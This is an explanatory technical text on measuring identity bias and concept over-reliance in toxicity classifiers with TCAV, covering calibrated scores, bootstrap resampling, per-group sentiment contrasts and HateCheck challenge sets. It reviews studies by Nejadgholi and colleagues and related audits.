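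If τ is the standard error of the sensitivity at an input, setting α to 1/τ makes the score Φ(*S*/τ), which is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. This assumes that the errors are normally distributed and that every true value was equally plausible beforehand. A sensitivity of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.05 gives Φ(0.4), or 0.66, whereas the ordinary count gives 1. With a standard error of 0.01, the same sensitivity gives 0.98.

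For a difference of means, the tester can calculate τ from the contributions of the individual texts:

τ² = *s*₂²/*n*₂ + *s*₁²/*n*₁

*s*₂² is the variance of the contributions across the *n*₂ concept texts, and *s*₁² is their variance across the *n*₁ reference texts. Each input has its own gradient and therefore its own τ. *S*/τ is the t statistic for comparing the averages of two groups, where each text is one observation no matter how many CAVs are made from the texts.

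The formula also shows that collecting more random comments as reference texts can't fully make up for having only 100 adjectives. Even an unlimited number of comments would remove the second term but leave the first, which depends on the number of adjectives. In a supplementary experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples and found that larger sets made the CAV and the sensitivities more stable, but affected the TCAV score less regularly.

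The calibrated score measures how certain the tester can be about the direction of an effect, but it is a poor measure of the effect's size. With enough texts, even a tiny positive sensitivity gets a score close to 1. If a tester used 400 sentences about women and 100 about Muslims, the scores could differ even if the classifier responded equally to both groups. A fairness test should compare average slopes, as the specification for the toxicity model does, and use such probabilities only to express how sure the tester is.

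### Split the texts or pool them

The two papers give opposite advice on how to use a fixed number of texts. Wenkmann and Garreau would split the texts into groups, train a CAV on each, and average the TCAV scores, while Schnoor and colleagues would train one CAV on all the texts and smooth the score.

The case for splitting assumes that the concept texts are fixed, that the runs are independent, and that a single run's score is about equally noisy whether the run uses many reference texts or few. The last assumption holds when borderline inputs dominate. Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller batches make each CAV less precise, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. Their own results treat both the concept texts and the reference texts as random. They also assume that errors are normally distributed and that the CAV's covariance matrix is known, though in practice the tester has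 to estimate that matrix.

We can use their model to compare the methods at one input. For the table, we split the texts into five batches. A neutral concept has a true sensitivity of 0, and a concept with a clear effect has a true sensitivity of twice the standard error that the pooled CAV would have.

| Method | Neutral concept: average score | Neutral concept: variance | Clear effect: average score | Clear effect: variance |
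|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled CAV, ordinary count | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.98 | 0.022 |
| Five CAVs, averaged | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.81 | 0.030 |
| One pooled CAV, smoothed to match the five | 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.81 | 0.015 |
| One pooled CAV, calibrated | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.92 | 0.017 |

Splitting helps greatly when the concept is neutral, which supports Wenkmann and Garreau, but it makes the score noisier and less decisive when the effect is clear. In both cases, the matched version of α-TCAV has the same average as the five CAVs and a lower variance. Schnoor and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher under their assumptions.

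However, smoothing does not fully solve the problem it was designed for. For a neutral concept, the variances of the scores, including the two smoothed ones, do not change with the number of texts. As the sensitivity approaches 0, its standard error shrinks at the same rate, so the ratio *S*/τ fluctuates as much as before. The calibrated score for a neutral concept at one input is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

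Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten classes and 250 redrawn CAVs per setting. The ordinary score was the most variable, and the matched version stayed close to the average of five CAVs with less variance. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts. The choice of reference examples did matter, because some attributes are more common in some species, so a CAV for the attribute partly captured the species. The calibrated probabilities can't reveal this error because they describe only the noise around the direction the examples define.

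For a test of sentiment, pooling seems the better choice. Reference comments are easy to collect, so the tester can use many of them, and dividing 100 adjectives into five batches would leave only 20 in each. The tester can also avoid the dispute by making the average slope the main result. The average slope reflects the size of each sensitivity as well as its sign, so an input with a sensitivity near zero contributes almost nothing, whatever its sign. Its variance also keeps falling as the tester adds concept and reference texts. If the tester also wants to report a TCAV score, the calibrated version from the pooled CAV is suitable, with the ordinary score beside it for comparison with earlier studies.

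### 270 chances to be wrong

If the classifier ignored sentiment and identity, testing each of the toxicity study's 270 average scores at the 5% level would still be expected to give 13.5 significant results by chance. Kim and colleagues' correction halves the significance level, reducing the expected number to about seven.

The full Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/270, or about 0.0002, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The COVID study's threshold of 0.001 would allow an average of 0.27 false alarms in 270 tests. But neither threshold limits false alarms as intended if the p-values are wrong. When the standard error is ten times too small, a difference that appears to reach p = 0.001 is only about a third of the true standard error, and noise alone produces a difference at least that large about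 74% of the time.

The 270 tests are also dependent on one another, because the same 100 adjectives appear with every subject in a band and all six logits come from the same representation. An unusual set of adjectives could therefore cause a dozen false alarms at once, which might look like a consistent pattern of bias. The Bonferroni correction is still valid but stricter than necessary.

To show that a classifier treats two groups differently, a tester has to test the difference between their slopes. Finding a significant slope for one group and not for the other isn't enough. Suppose the slopes are 0.30 for women and 0.15 for disabled people, each estimated independently with a standard error of 0.10. The first slope is three standard errors above 0 and the second is only one and a half, so only the first is significant. But the difference of 0.15 has a standard error of 0.14, so it could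 easily be noise.

Sampling noise can also make an even-handed classifier fail the rule that the smallest group slope must be at least four-fifths of the largest. The gap between the smallest and largest of seven noisy estimates tends to be wider than the gap between the true slopes. If all seven true slopes were 1.0 and each estimate had an independent standard error of 0.1, the smallest estimate would average about 0.86 and the largest about 1.14. The ratio of these averages is about 0.76, so the classifier would typically fail.

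### A protocol that resamples the words

The remedy is to resample the adjectives and rebuild the whole calculation each time, a procedure that statisticians call the bootstrap. For the toxicity model it could go as follows:

1. List the comparisons before computing anything. For the four-fifths rule, compute *s*(A) − 0.8 × *s*(B) for every ordered pair of groups, where *s* is the average slope. A negative value breaks the rule. Seven groups and the three labels for which the specification expects an effect give 126 comparisons.
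2. For each group, subtract the average representation of the neutral sentences from that of the negative ones, using all the adjectives. Scale the resulting CAV to length 1 and average the slope over the input comments.
3. Draw 100 negative adjectives at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same with the neutral adjectives and the input comments. Use the same draw for every group and label, then repeat step 2 and all the comparisons.
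4. Repeat step 3 about 2,000 times. The standard deviation of a comparison across the repeats is its standard error.
5. In each repeat, measure how far every comparison has moved from its original value, in standard errors, and record the largest movement. The value that 95% of these maxima stay below is the margin for all 126 comparisons.
6. Give each comparison an interval of that many standard errors on either side of its original value. The classifier breaks the rule if an interval lies entirely below 0 and meets it if all of them lie above 0. In any other case the result is undecided.

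When every group uses the same draw, an unusually harsh set of adjectives raises all the slopes together, so much of that noise cancels in the comparisons. Using the largest movement in step 5 corrects for the number of tests and accounts for their overlap.

The same procedure works for the other entries in the specification, but where the predicted effect is zero, the whole interval has to lie within the range the tester has declared negligible, such as the spread of slopes along random concepts. If the interval only had to include 0, a test with very few adjectives would always pass.

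The intervals apply to other common adjectives of the same kind, but not to every way of being negative or to other sentence patterns. Two or three families of templates are too few to resample, so the tester should report the results for each family separately. If a result is undecided, the tester needs more adjectives, because running more repeats will not help. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many adjectives, which the tester can look for in the same lexicon.

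## Comparing sensitivity to sentiment across identity groups

Nejadgholi and colleagues first measured the toxicity model's response to sentiment in sentences that name no group. They then put the names of seven groups into the same sentences and checked whether the response changed. They published the results in December 2022 in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language.

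### Sentences that name no group

In the first stage, the researchers computed plain-average TCAV scores for "They are [word]" sentences at five levels of sentiment. As a simpler check, they also appended the sentences to random tweets and recorded how much the model's probabilities rose on average.

| Concept | TCAV score, toxicity | TCAV score, insult | Rise in probability, toxicity | Rise in probability, insult |
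|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Negative | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very positive | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Very negative and very positive mixed | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Random tweets | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

The two measures agree for the five levels of sentiment. Negative words make the model more likely to predict toxicity and insult, very negative words have a stronger effect, and neutral and positive words have little effect.

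The TCAV score and the rise in probability give different results for the mixed concept. Its negative and positive parts largely cancel when a CAV averages them, whereas its rise in probability is the average of the changes from its two halves. For toxicity, half the sentences add about 0.22 to the probability and the other half subtract about 0.01. A concept can therefore have a low TCAV score even when half its sentences make a comment look much more toxic.

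For the other four labels, no level of sentiment scored above 0.01 or raised the probability by more than 0.01. The zeros are weak evidence when they come from plain averages, and this result gives them only limited support because these labels have very low probabilities to begin with. A sentence that raised the probability of a threat from 0.001 to 0.01 would add 2.3 to the logit, but the average would show a rise of only 0.009.

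### Seven groups and two baselines

In the second stage, the sentences had the form "[subject] are [word]". The seven group names came from *HateCheck* (2020), a collection of test sentences for hate speech detectors. As baselines, Nejadgholi and colleagues added "These people" and "These things". They expected an unbiased classifier to show roughly the same pattern for every group as for "These people", with high scores for negative sentiment and scores near 0 for the rest. These are the TCAV scores for toxicity:

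| Subject | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
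| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| These things | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier comes closest to the expected pattern for women. At the other extreme, moving a random tweet's representation towards "Gay people are [very positive word]" raises the toxicity logit for 93% of tweets. The figure is nearly as high for Black people, and 57% for Muslims. For immigrants and trans people, even neutral words raise the logit.

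The identity attack label shows the same problem more strongly. Very positive sentences scored 0.99 for gay people, 0.99 for Black people and 0.97 for Muslims. Neutral sentences scored at least 0.92 for every group except disabled people, for whom the score was 0 at every sentiment level. Neutral sentences about women scored 0.98 for identity attack, even though the toxicity scores for women look fine.

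The results are better for the insult label. Very negative sentences scored at least 0.97 for six of the seven groups, and very positive sentences scored 0 for all seven. The groups differ on neutral sentences, which scored 0.95 for Black people and 0.91 for gay people, but 0 for women and 0.13 for "These people".

Sentences about gay people scored between 0.73 and 0.88 for sexually explicit content at all five levels of sentiment, while no other subject scored above 0 for this label. Sentences about Muslims scored 0.33 for threat when their words were very negative and 0.20 when they were neutral.

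Two claims in the paper's discussion go further than its figures support. The first is that "Black people are wonderful" makes a text more likely to count as an insult, but the insult score for very positive sentences about Black people is 0. The second is that the model is insensitive even to very negative sentiment about disabled people, but its scores for those sentences are 0.41 for toxicity and 0.70 for insult, compared with 0.93 and 0.97 for "These people". Both scores for disabled people have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is roughly their standard error because each CAV uses half of the sentences. The toxicity score is therefore about two and a half standard errors below the one for "These people", but the insult score is only a little more than one standard error below. With moderately negative words, the gap is clear for both toxicity (0.01 against 0.83) and insult (0.13 against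 0.92).

The figures for disabled people also appear to contain a copying error, since the rows for obscene and threat are identical to those for toxicity and insult. It would be worth rerunning that part of the test before relying on it.

### Other names, other classifiers

Wording unrelated to identity can also change these scores. With moderately negative adjectives, "They are [word]" scored 0.47 for toxicity and "These people are [word]" scored 0.83. A difference of that size between two groups would look like serious bias.

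This matters most for disabled people, because people use many different terms for them. Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, tested the "unbiased" model from Unitary's Detoxify library. They took Reddit and Twitter posts about disability and replaced the words "disabled" and "disability" with other terms. The average toxicity score was 0.07 with clinical terms such as "hearing loss" and "visual impairment", close to the 0.04 for ordinary adjectives such as "new" and "big". It was 0.25 with five terms common in everyday discussion ("autistic", "deaf", "blind", "physically handicapped" and "mentally handicapped"). In short sentences such as "I have a [group] friend", the everyday terms added 0.10 to the score and the clinical terms added 0.01.

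So the model may react too little to "disabled people" and too much to "deaf" or "mentally handicapped". The averages don't show which of the five terms causes this, and many readers would find "mentally handicapped" offensive in itself. Still, a result for one name can't be generalized to the whole group. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020) similarly reports that the strength of bias in two earlier classifiers depended on how a sentence mentioned disability.

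Other classifiers also have trouble with positive statements. *HateCheck* includes 189 sentences such as "I love [group]" and "[group] are great". In December 2020, Perspective's identity attack score wrongly flagged 46% of them. A BERT classifier trained on a widely used set of tweets flagged 78%, and a second, trained on different tweets, flagged 47%. The second BERT classifier also correctly classified only 37% of all the test sentences that mentioned disabled people, compared with 74% for gay people. Perspective's accuracy was about 80% for every group, so comparing its accuracy across groups would not have revealed its errors on positive statements.

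Nejadgholi and colleagues state several limits of their work. They used a single sentence pattern and had to name the groups in advance, and they included only seven. The method also needs access to at least some of the model's layers, and it can't be used to test whether the model treats comments *written by* Muslims or disabled people fairly.

They add that a model with all the expected sensitivities may still be unfair. Surprising scores can reveal a bias, but expected scores apply only to the concept, groups and sentences tested.

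### The name or the sentiment

A CAV made from sentences such as "Muslims are wonderful" contains both the name and the compliment, so either could be the reason for a high score. Nejadgholi and colleagues attribute the high scores for positive sentiment to over-reliance on the identity term, which seems right, since it is hard to see why praise would make a comment toxic. But the sentences with negative words also contain the name. If the name can raise the score for praise, it can also raise or lower the score for criticism, so a difference between two groups in the "negative" column does not show that the model uses sentiment differently for them.

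Experiments with images show how misleading such a mixture can be. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks to recognise striped triangles in artificial pictures. When shapes of every kind came in every colour, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores. In a second version of the pictures, every red shape was a triangle, and "red" also had a high score because its CAV now included "triangle". The network had probably not started using colour, since it correctly classified all 2,374 pictures of striped triangles in a test set of 5,000.

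*ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a similar case with photographs of celebrities, in which beards and neckties both appear almost only on men. The CAVs for the two concepts point in nearly the same direction, and pushing an image generator towards "necktie" also produces moustaches. The paper argues that no method that examines one concept at a time can separate that concept's contribution from that of correlated concepts.

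The overlap in these examples came from the data, but in the sentences about groups it is there by design, because all 100 sentences for a concept contain the same name. This makes the problem worse but also easier to solve, since the tester knows exactly what is mixed in with the sentiment.

A small example with four invented groups shows what can go wrong. For each group, we take the slope of the toxicity logit along two plain averages, one of negative sentences about the group and one of positive sentences. We assume the slopes are the same for every input, so each TCAV score is either 0 or 1.

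| Group | Slope, negative sentences | Slope, positive sentences | TCAV score, negative | TCAV score, positive | Negative minus positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | −0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | +1.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | +1.5 | +1.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| D | −0.2 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

As the last column shows, replacing positive words with negative ones adds 1.0 to the slope for groups A, B and D, so the model gives sentiment the same weight for all three. It adds only 0.2 for C, the only group for which the model uses sentiment unequally. The names of B and D shift the slopes by a constant amount, whatever the adjective. Compared with A, both slopes are 0.9 higher for B and 0.8 lower for D. B and C nevertheless have the same TCAV scores, which suggest that the model has stopped distinguishing praise from abuse for both groups. The TCAV scores also suggest that the model treats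 A correctly and ignores sentiment about D.

The real toxicity scores fit the constant-per-name explanation surprisingly well. In that explanation, sentiment has the same effect for every subject, and each name adds a fixed amount. For every subject that scores above 0, the score falls as the words become more positive, and the subjects differ mainly in where it falls. For disabled people, it has nearly reached 0 by the moderately negative words. For "These people" it drops between negative and neutral, for women around neutral, and for immigrants and trans people between neutral and positive. For Muslims it is about halfway down at very positive, and for gay people and Black people it would presumably drop beyond the end of the scale. The insult scores look similar, since six of the seven groups go from almost 1 to 0 and differ mostly at neutral.

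On this reading, the missing response to negative sentiment about disabled people could be a case like group D. The model may distinguish "Disabled people are cruel" from "Disabled people are kind" as sharply as it does for other groups, but from a lower starting point. The fault would then lie in how the model treats the group's name, but abuse of disabled people would still get lower toxicity scores, and more of it would get past the filter.

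However, unequal effects of sentiment could produce the same scores. TCAV counts only the sign of the slope, so scores of 0.99 for negative sentences and 0.93 for positive ones could reflect a large drop in the slope or almost none. The published scores therefore don't show whether the model violates the equal-weight standard. But they give good reason to think it violates the specification's other requirement, that naming a group in a neutral sentence should have no effect. With neutral words, the TCAV score for toxicity was 0 for "These people" and at least 0.78 for five of the seven groups.

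A detector that reacted only to group names would flag neutral and positive statements about the same groups equally often. On the *HateCheck* sentences, the first BERT classifier came close to this, flagging 79% of the neutral statements and 78% of the positive ones. Perspective flagged 16% of the neutral statements and 46% of the positive ones, so names can't fully explain its errors. It may have flagged sentences like "I love [group]" because strong feelings about a group usually appear in hostile comments.

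### A possible cause in the training

The model was also trained to predict which identity groups a comment mentions, which may explain some of the differences between names. Unitary's list of these groups includes women, gay people, Muslims and Black people, and all three groups whose names raise toxicity even in very positive sentences are on it. Trans people, immigrants and people with physical disabilities are not on the list, and all three scored 0 with positive words.

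A model trained to predict the group must encode it clearly in its final representation, where the toxicity head can also use it. Women are the exception, perhaps because comments about them were less often toxic in the training data. Seven groups are too few to confirm this explanation, but training the same model without the group-prediction task and comparing the scores would test it.

The competition's metric would not have fully exposed such a fault either. Unitary explains that it contains three comparisons for each group, besides the model's overall performance. Suppose the model adds a constant to the logit of every comment that mentions Muslims:

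- The first comparison ranks toxic against harmless comments that all mention Muslims. The constant raises both kinds equally, so the result stays the same.
- The second ranks toxic comments that don't mention Muslims against harmless ones that do. The constant makes this result worse.
- The third ranks toxic comments that mention Muslims against harmless ones that don't. The constant makes this result better.

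The metric combines all three, so the improvement in the third can offset some of the damage in the second.

### A contrast within each group

The remedy is to compute a separate CAV for each group before comparing groups. For a group *g*, the CAV *v*(*g*) is the average representation of the negative sentences about that group minus the average representation of the positive ones.

The contrast *c*(*g*) is the average slope of the label's logit along *v*(*g*) over the input comments. The vector *v*(*g*) is a relative CAV like those of Kim and colleagues, except that it comes from comparing averages instead of fitting a boundary.

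A sensitivity is a sum of products, so the sensitivity along the difference of two vectors is exactly the difference of their sensitivities, even if the head is not linear. The contrasts in the example are therefore the numbers in its last column. Subtracting one average from the other removes whatever the name adds to both, along with everything else the two sets of sentences share. This leaves the effect of sentiment, including any change in that effect due to the group, which is what is being tested.

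Contrasting the sentences with random tweets does not achieve this, because the tweets mostly don't name these groups and the resulting CAVs still contain the names. In 2023, Nejadgholi and colleagues tested the same classifier again, fitting a boundary between random tweets and sentences that combined the seven group names with words for anger and disgust. The score was 0.67, which did not differ significantly from the 0.5 for random concepts. In 2022, very negative sentences had scored at least 0.97 for toxicity with six of the seven names. The two tests also used different negative words, but the gap suggests that scores close to 1 depend partly on how the tester builds the CAV.

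The specification requires steps of equal length for every group, so the tester scales each CAV, *v*(*g*), to length 1. This can hide unequal use of sentiment that arises before the last layer. Suppose the negative and positive averages are 2 apart for immigrants and 1 apart for disabled people, and the logit rises by 0.5 per unit of distance for both. With equal steps, the two groups get the same contrast. Without scaling, the contrasts are 1.0 and 0.5, because the earlier layers have made "Disabled people are cruel" and "Disabled people are kind" more alike than the same sentences about immigrants. The scaled contrast shows how the head uses sentiment, while the unscaled one comes closer to showing how the whole model uses it. A fairness test should report both, but the unscaled contrast seems the better basis for the verdict, since the concern is what happens to comments. The tester should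 record this choice in the specification before the test.

The tester can also split the contrast at the neutral words into two parts, negative minus neutral and neutral minus positive, which add up to the whole if the tester does not rescale them. Suppose the parts are 0.9 and 0.1 for women, and 0.5 and 0.5 for Muslims. The totals are equal, but criticism of women counts for almost twice as much as criticism of Muslims. The specification is about negative sentiment, so the first part determines whether a model meets it. The whole contrast is a useful first check because its ends are further apart, so noise affects it less.

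### What would count as unequal use

The model uses sentiment unequally if one group's contrast is less than four-fifths of another's by more than sampling noise can explain. In the example, C's contrast is a fifth of A's, so the model would fail for C if the interval were narrow enough.

The test should judge the effect of a group's name separately, by comparing neutral sentences about the group with neutral sentences about "these people". If the neutral sentences for A and B lie halfway between the negative and positive ones, B's name adds 0.9 more to the logit than A's. With a nearly linear head, this would raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.71. The specification allows only 0.2 on the logit scale, so the model would fail for B, though for a different reason than for C.

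*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022), by the same four researchers, measures reliance on names in another way, by estimating how necessary and how sufficient an identity term is for a hate speech label. It uses openly hateful sentences about women and Muslims. The paper's hypothesis is that high sufficiency indicates a model that is over-sensitive to the term, and low necessity indicates a model that relies too little on the term and too much on the context. The second error matters for identity attack, where a good classifier has to consider who the target is.

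Some of the negative adjectives describe misfortune and others express condemnation. This mixture can also create a difference between groups, so the tester should compute the contrast separately for each kind. If the contrast is smaller for disabled people only with words of misfortune, the model may be treating those words as expressions of sympathy, which is reasonable. If it is also smaller with "cruel" and "disgusting", the model protects disabled people from abuse less than it protects other groups.

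## Testing whether the concept alone decides the label

Under the standard of proportion, the concept alone must not decide the label. Testing whether a classifier meets this standard requires texts that contain the concept but don't deserve the label, because comparing groups can't show it.

Nejadgholi and colleagues developed a test of this kind in their 2023 study. They say a classifier has learned false global sufficiency if it gives the label to every text that contains the concept, regardless of context, even though the concept alone does not determine the correct label. "Global" means that the rule holds across a whole dataset, whereas local sufficiency concerns whether a single prediction stays the same when the words around a feature change. Few classifiers follow such a rule without exception, so they measure how closely each one follows it.

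The error resembles a spurious correlation, but the remedy is different. In a spurious correlation, the feature has nothing to do with the label, and the model learned to use it because of some third factor. For instance, if most of the abusive comments in the training data came from a football forum, a model might treat club names as a sign of abuse, and it would improve by ignoring them. But a model that ignored negative sentiment would miss a lot of abuse, so it has to consider both the sentiment and the rest of the sentence. A test that only checks whether the model reacts to sentiment can't find this error, because a good model also reacts to sentiment.

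### Who gets flagged by mistake

This error is most likely to affect people who describe their own mistreatment. Members of marginalised groups use negative words when they discuss discrimination, and Nejadgholi and colleagues warn that a classifier may therefore mistake their comments for abuse. They give this example of a harmless sentence: "We should admit that in our society, they are oppressed."

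Commercial systems make related mistakes. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five moderation services and examined a sample of the harmless texts they had flagged as hate. Counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate, made up 6% to 9% of these errors, depending on the service. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong et al., 2025) tested AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming site Twitch, on sentences in which a language model used sensitive expressions in an educational or empowering way. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of them. The concept here is sensitive vocabulary rather than sentiment, but the fault is the same.

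Gunturi, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?*, collected counter-stories, in which Reddit users answer a racial stereotype with a personal story. They warn that a moderation system that can't account for context may flag such stories as toxic and miss the harm the stereotypes do.

### A challenge set from *HateCheck*

In a challenge set, every text contains the concept, but only some have the label. Nejadgholi and colleagues took theirs from *HateCheck*, which drew on interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote hateful remarks to criticise them, so *HateCheck* includes such cases. Five trained annotators checked each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, *HateCheck* dropped the template that had produced the sentence.

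The 2023 study used two of the collection's 29 tests, with 140 sentences from each:

- F2 contains hateful descriptions, such as "[group] are disgusting."
- F21 contains objections to such descriptions, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting."

The sentences in both tests name a group and describe it in very negative words, so a classifier can only tell the two sets apart by context. When *HateCheck* appeared in 2020, Perspective classified 95.7% of the F2 sentences correctly but only 18.4% of the F21 sentences.

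The study compared three RoBERTa classifiers, named after their training data. "Civil" is the Unitary model from the 2022 study. "Jigsaw" was trained on the same news-site comments and about 160,000 comments by Wikipedia editors. "TweetEval" was pretrained on 58 million tweets, then fine-tuned on about 12,000 labelled tweets to detect offensive language.

Different platforms use different thresholds, so Nejadgholi and colleagues computed the accuracy on the challenge set at every threshold from 0 to 1 and plotted it as a curve. They subtracted the area under the curve from 1:

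false sufficiency = 1 − area under the accuracy curve

The scores were 0.41 for Civil, 0.40 for Jigsaw and 0.50 for TweetEval.

There is a simpler way to write this score. At a threshold *t*, the accuracy is the average of two shares: the hateful sentences with a probability above *t* and the harmless ones with a probability of at most *t*. Over all thresholds, the area under the first share is the mean probability of the hateful sentences, *m*₁, and the area under the second is 1 − *m*₀, where *m*₀ is the mean probability of the harmless sentences. Therefore

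false sufficiency = ½ × [1 − (*m*₁ − *m*₀)]

The score depends only on the gap between the mean probabilities for the objections and the insults. This gap was 0.18 for Civil, 0.20 for Jigsaw and zero for TweetEval.

The formula also has a weakness. A classifier that gives every sentence a probability of 0.99 scores 0.50, but so does one that gives every sentence 0.01, although the second has not learned that the concept is sufficient for anything. This can happen in practice. SiftNinja, a commercial tool that *HateCheck* also tested, flagged none of the F2 sentences and about 21% of the F21 sentences. If we count its decisions as probabilities of 0 and 1, its false sufficiency is 0.60, worse than TweetEval's, even though it left nearly all the sentences unflagged.

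This does not undermine the result for TweetEval, because all three classifiers gave most sentences in both halves a high probability. But a tester who uses the score should also report *m*₁, *m*₀ and the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags at the platform's threshold.

The group names also make the score ambiguous. Every sentence in both halves contains one, so a classifier that flagged any mention of Muslims would get the same poor score as one that flagged any negative description. Adding positive sentences about the same groups would distinguish the two faults, since only the first classifier would flag them.

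### The size of the sensitivities

Writing a challenge set takes work, and Nejadgholi and colleagues wanted a measure that needs only a list of words. They introduced the TCAV magnitude for this purpose:

TCAV magnitude = (sum of all positive *S*(*x*)) / (number of *x* in *X*)

If four inputs have sensitivities of −2, −1, 1 and 5, the magnitude is (1 + 5) / 4 = 1.5. Negative sensitivities count as zero, so the magnitude is larger than the average sensitivity, which is 0.75. The magnitude is also positive for a concept that raises the logit as often as it lowers it, so it has to be compared with a random baseline.

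The researchers defined the concept by combining 368 words for disgust and anger with the seven group names, and they used 2,000 tweets as inputs. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Measure | Civil | Jigsaw | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sufficiency | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| TCAV score | 0.67 (0.05) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| TCAV score, random concept | 0.5 (0.4) | 0.7 (0.4) | 0.7 (0.4) |
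| TCAV magnitude | 0.05 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.01) | 0.15 (0.03) |
| TCAV magnitude, random concept | 0.00 (0.01) | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.01 (0.01) |

Nejadgholi and colleagues take a high TCAV score to mean that the classifier associates the concept with the label, and a high magnitude to mean that the concept may override the context. By this reading, the Jigsaw classifier associates negative descriptions with abuse but doesn't over-rely on them, while the TweetEval classifier does.

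The TCAV scores of 1 are weaker evidence than they look, because the random concepts averaged 0.7. Random concepts tend to score near either 0 or 1, so more than half of them were probably close to 1 as well. For TweetEval, the magnitude distinguishes the concept from random ones much better, since 0.15 is far outside their range.

### Where the two measures disagree

The researchers then repeated the comparison with four separate emotions and with groups that *HateCheck* does not treat as protected, such as doctors, football players and "my neighbours". For each emotion, they wrote five abusive and five harmless templates and filled each with eight groups, giving 40 sentences of each kind. For the TCAV measures, they used sentences of the form "They are [word]".

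| Measure | Classifier | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sufficiency | Civil | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| False sufficiency | Jigsaw | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| False sufficiency | TweetEval | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| TCAV score | Civil | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| TCAV score | Jigsaw | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| TCAV score | TweetEval | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
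| TCAV magnitude | Civil | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| TCAV magnitude | Jigsaw | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| TCAV magnitude | TweetEval | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the concept-based measures give similar insights to the challenge set, but this agreement depends on one classifier, TweetEval, which has the highest false sufficiency and the highest magnitude for every emotion. For all four emotions, Civil has a higher false sufficiency than Jigsaw but a lower magnitude. The correlation between false sufficiency and magnitude is 0.54 over all twelve pairs, and −0.57 without TweetEval's four.

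The clearest case is anger, for which Civil and TweetEval have almost the same false sufficiency (0.35 and 0.36) but very different magnitudes (0.02 and 0.17). The weakness of the challenge-set score may explain this. Civil hardly responds to angry words, so it may have given low probabilities to both the abusive and the harmless sentences, while TweetEval may have given high probabilities to both. Either pattern would produce a small gap between the means. If so, only TweetEval treats anger as sufficient, while Civil misses abuse. The mean probabilities for the abusive and harmless sentences would show whether this explanation is correct.

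This second challenge set also has a flaw that the first one lacks. In F2 and F21, "disgusting" appears in both hateful and harmless sentences. In the study's printed examples for the four emotions, however, the two kinds of sentence use different emotion words. For example, an abusive sentence calls a group "abhorrent", while its harmless counterpart says that the group were "infuriated by the injustice". A classifier could separate these by the emotion words alone. Jigsaw's good score of 0.08 for disgust may therefore show that it recognizes insulting words, which is useful but isn't what the test is meant to measure. A tester can avoid this by using every emotion word in both an abusive and a harmless sentence.

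### Magnitudes need a common scale

A more basic problem with comparing magnitudes between classifiers is that two classifiers can make the same decisions but have different magnitudes. Suppose we double every weight and the constant in the last step of a classifier's head. Every logit doubles, and so do the gradient, every sensitivity and the TCAV magnitude. But each logit keeps its sign, so with the threshold at a logit of 0, the classifier's decisions don't change.

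Doubling the logits also changes the challenge-set score, and can move it in the opposite direction from the magnitude. Suppose every hateful sentence has a logit of 1.5 and every harmless one a logit of −1. The probabilities are 0.82 and 0.27, and the false sufficiency is 0.23. After doubling, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.12, and the false sufficiency is 0.08. The doubled magnitude suggests that the classifier relies on the concept twice as much, while the lower false sufficiency suggests that it relies on the concept much less, even though no decision has changed.

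Developers trained the three classifiers separately on different data, so their logits can have different scales. One remedy is to take each magnitude, subtract the average magnitude for the same classifier's random concepts, and divide by the standard deviation of those random magnitudes. Doubling the logits doubles the magnitude, the average and the standard deviation, so the result stays the same. For the sentences about protected groups, the result is about 14 for TweetEval, about 5 for Civil and slightly below 0 for Jigsaw.

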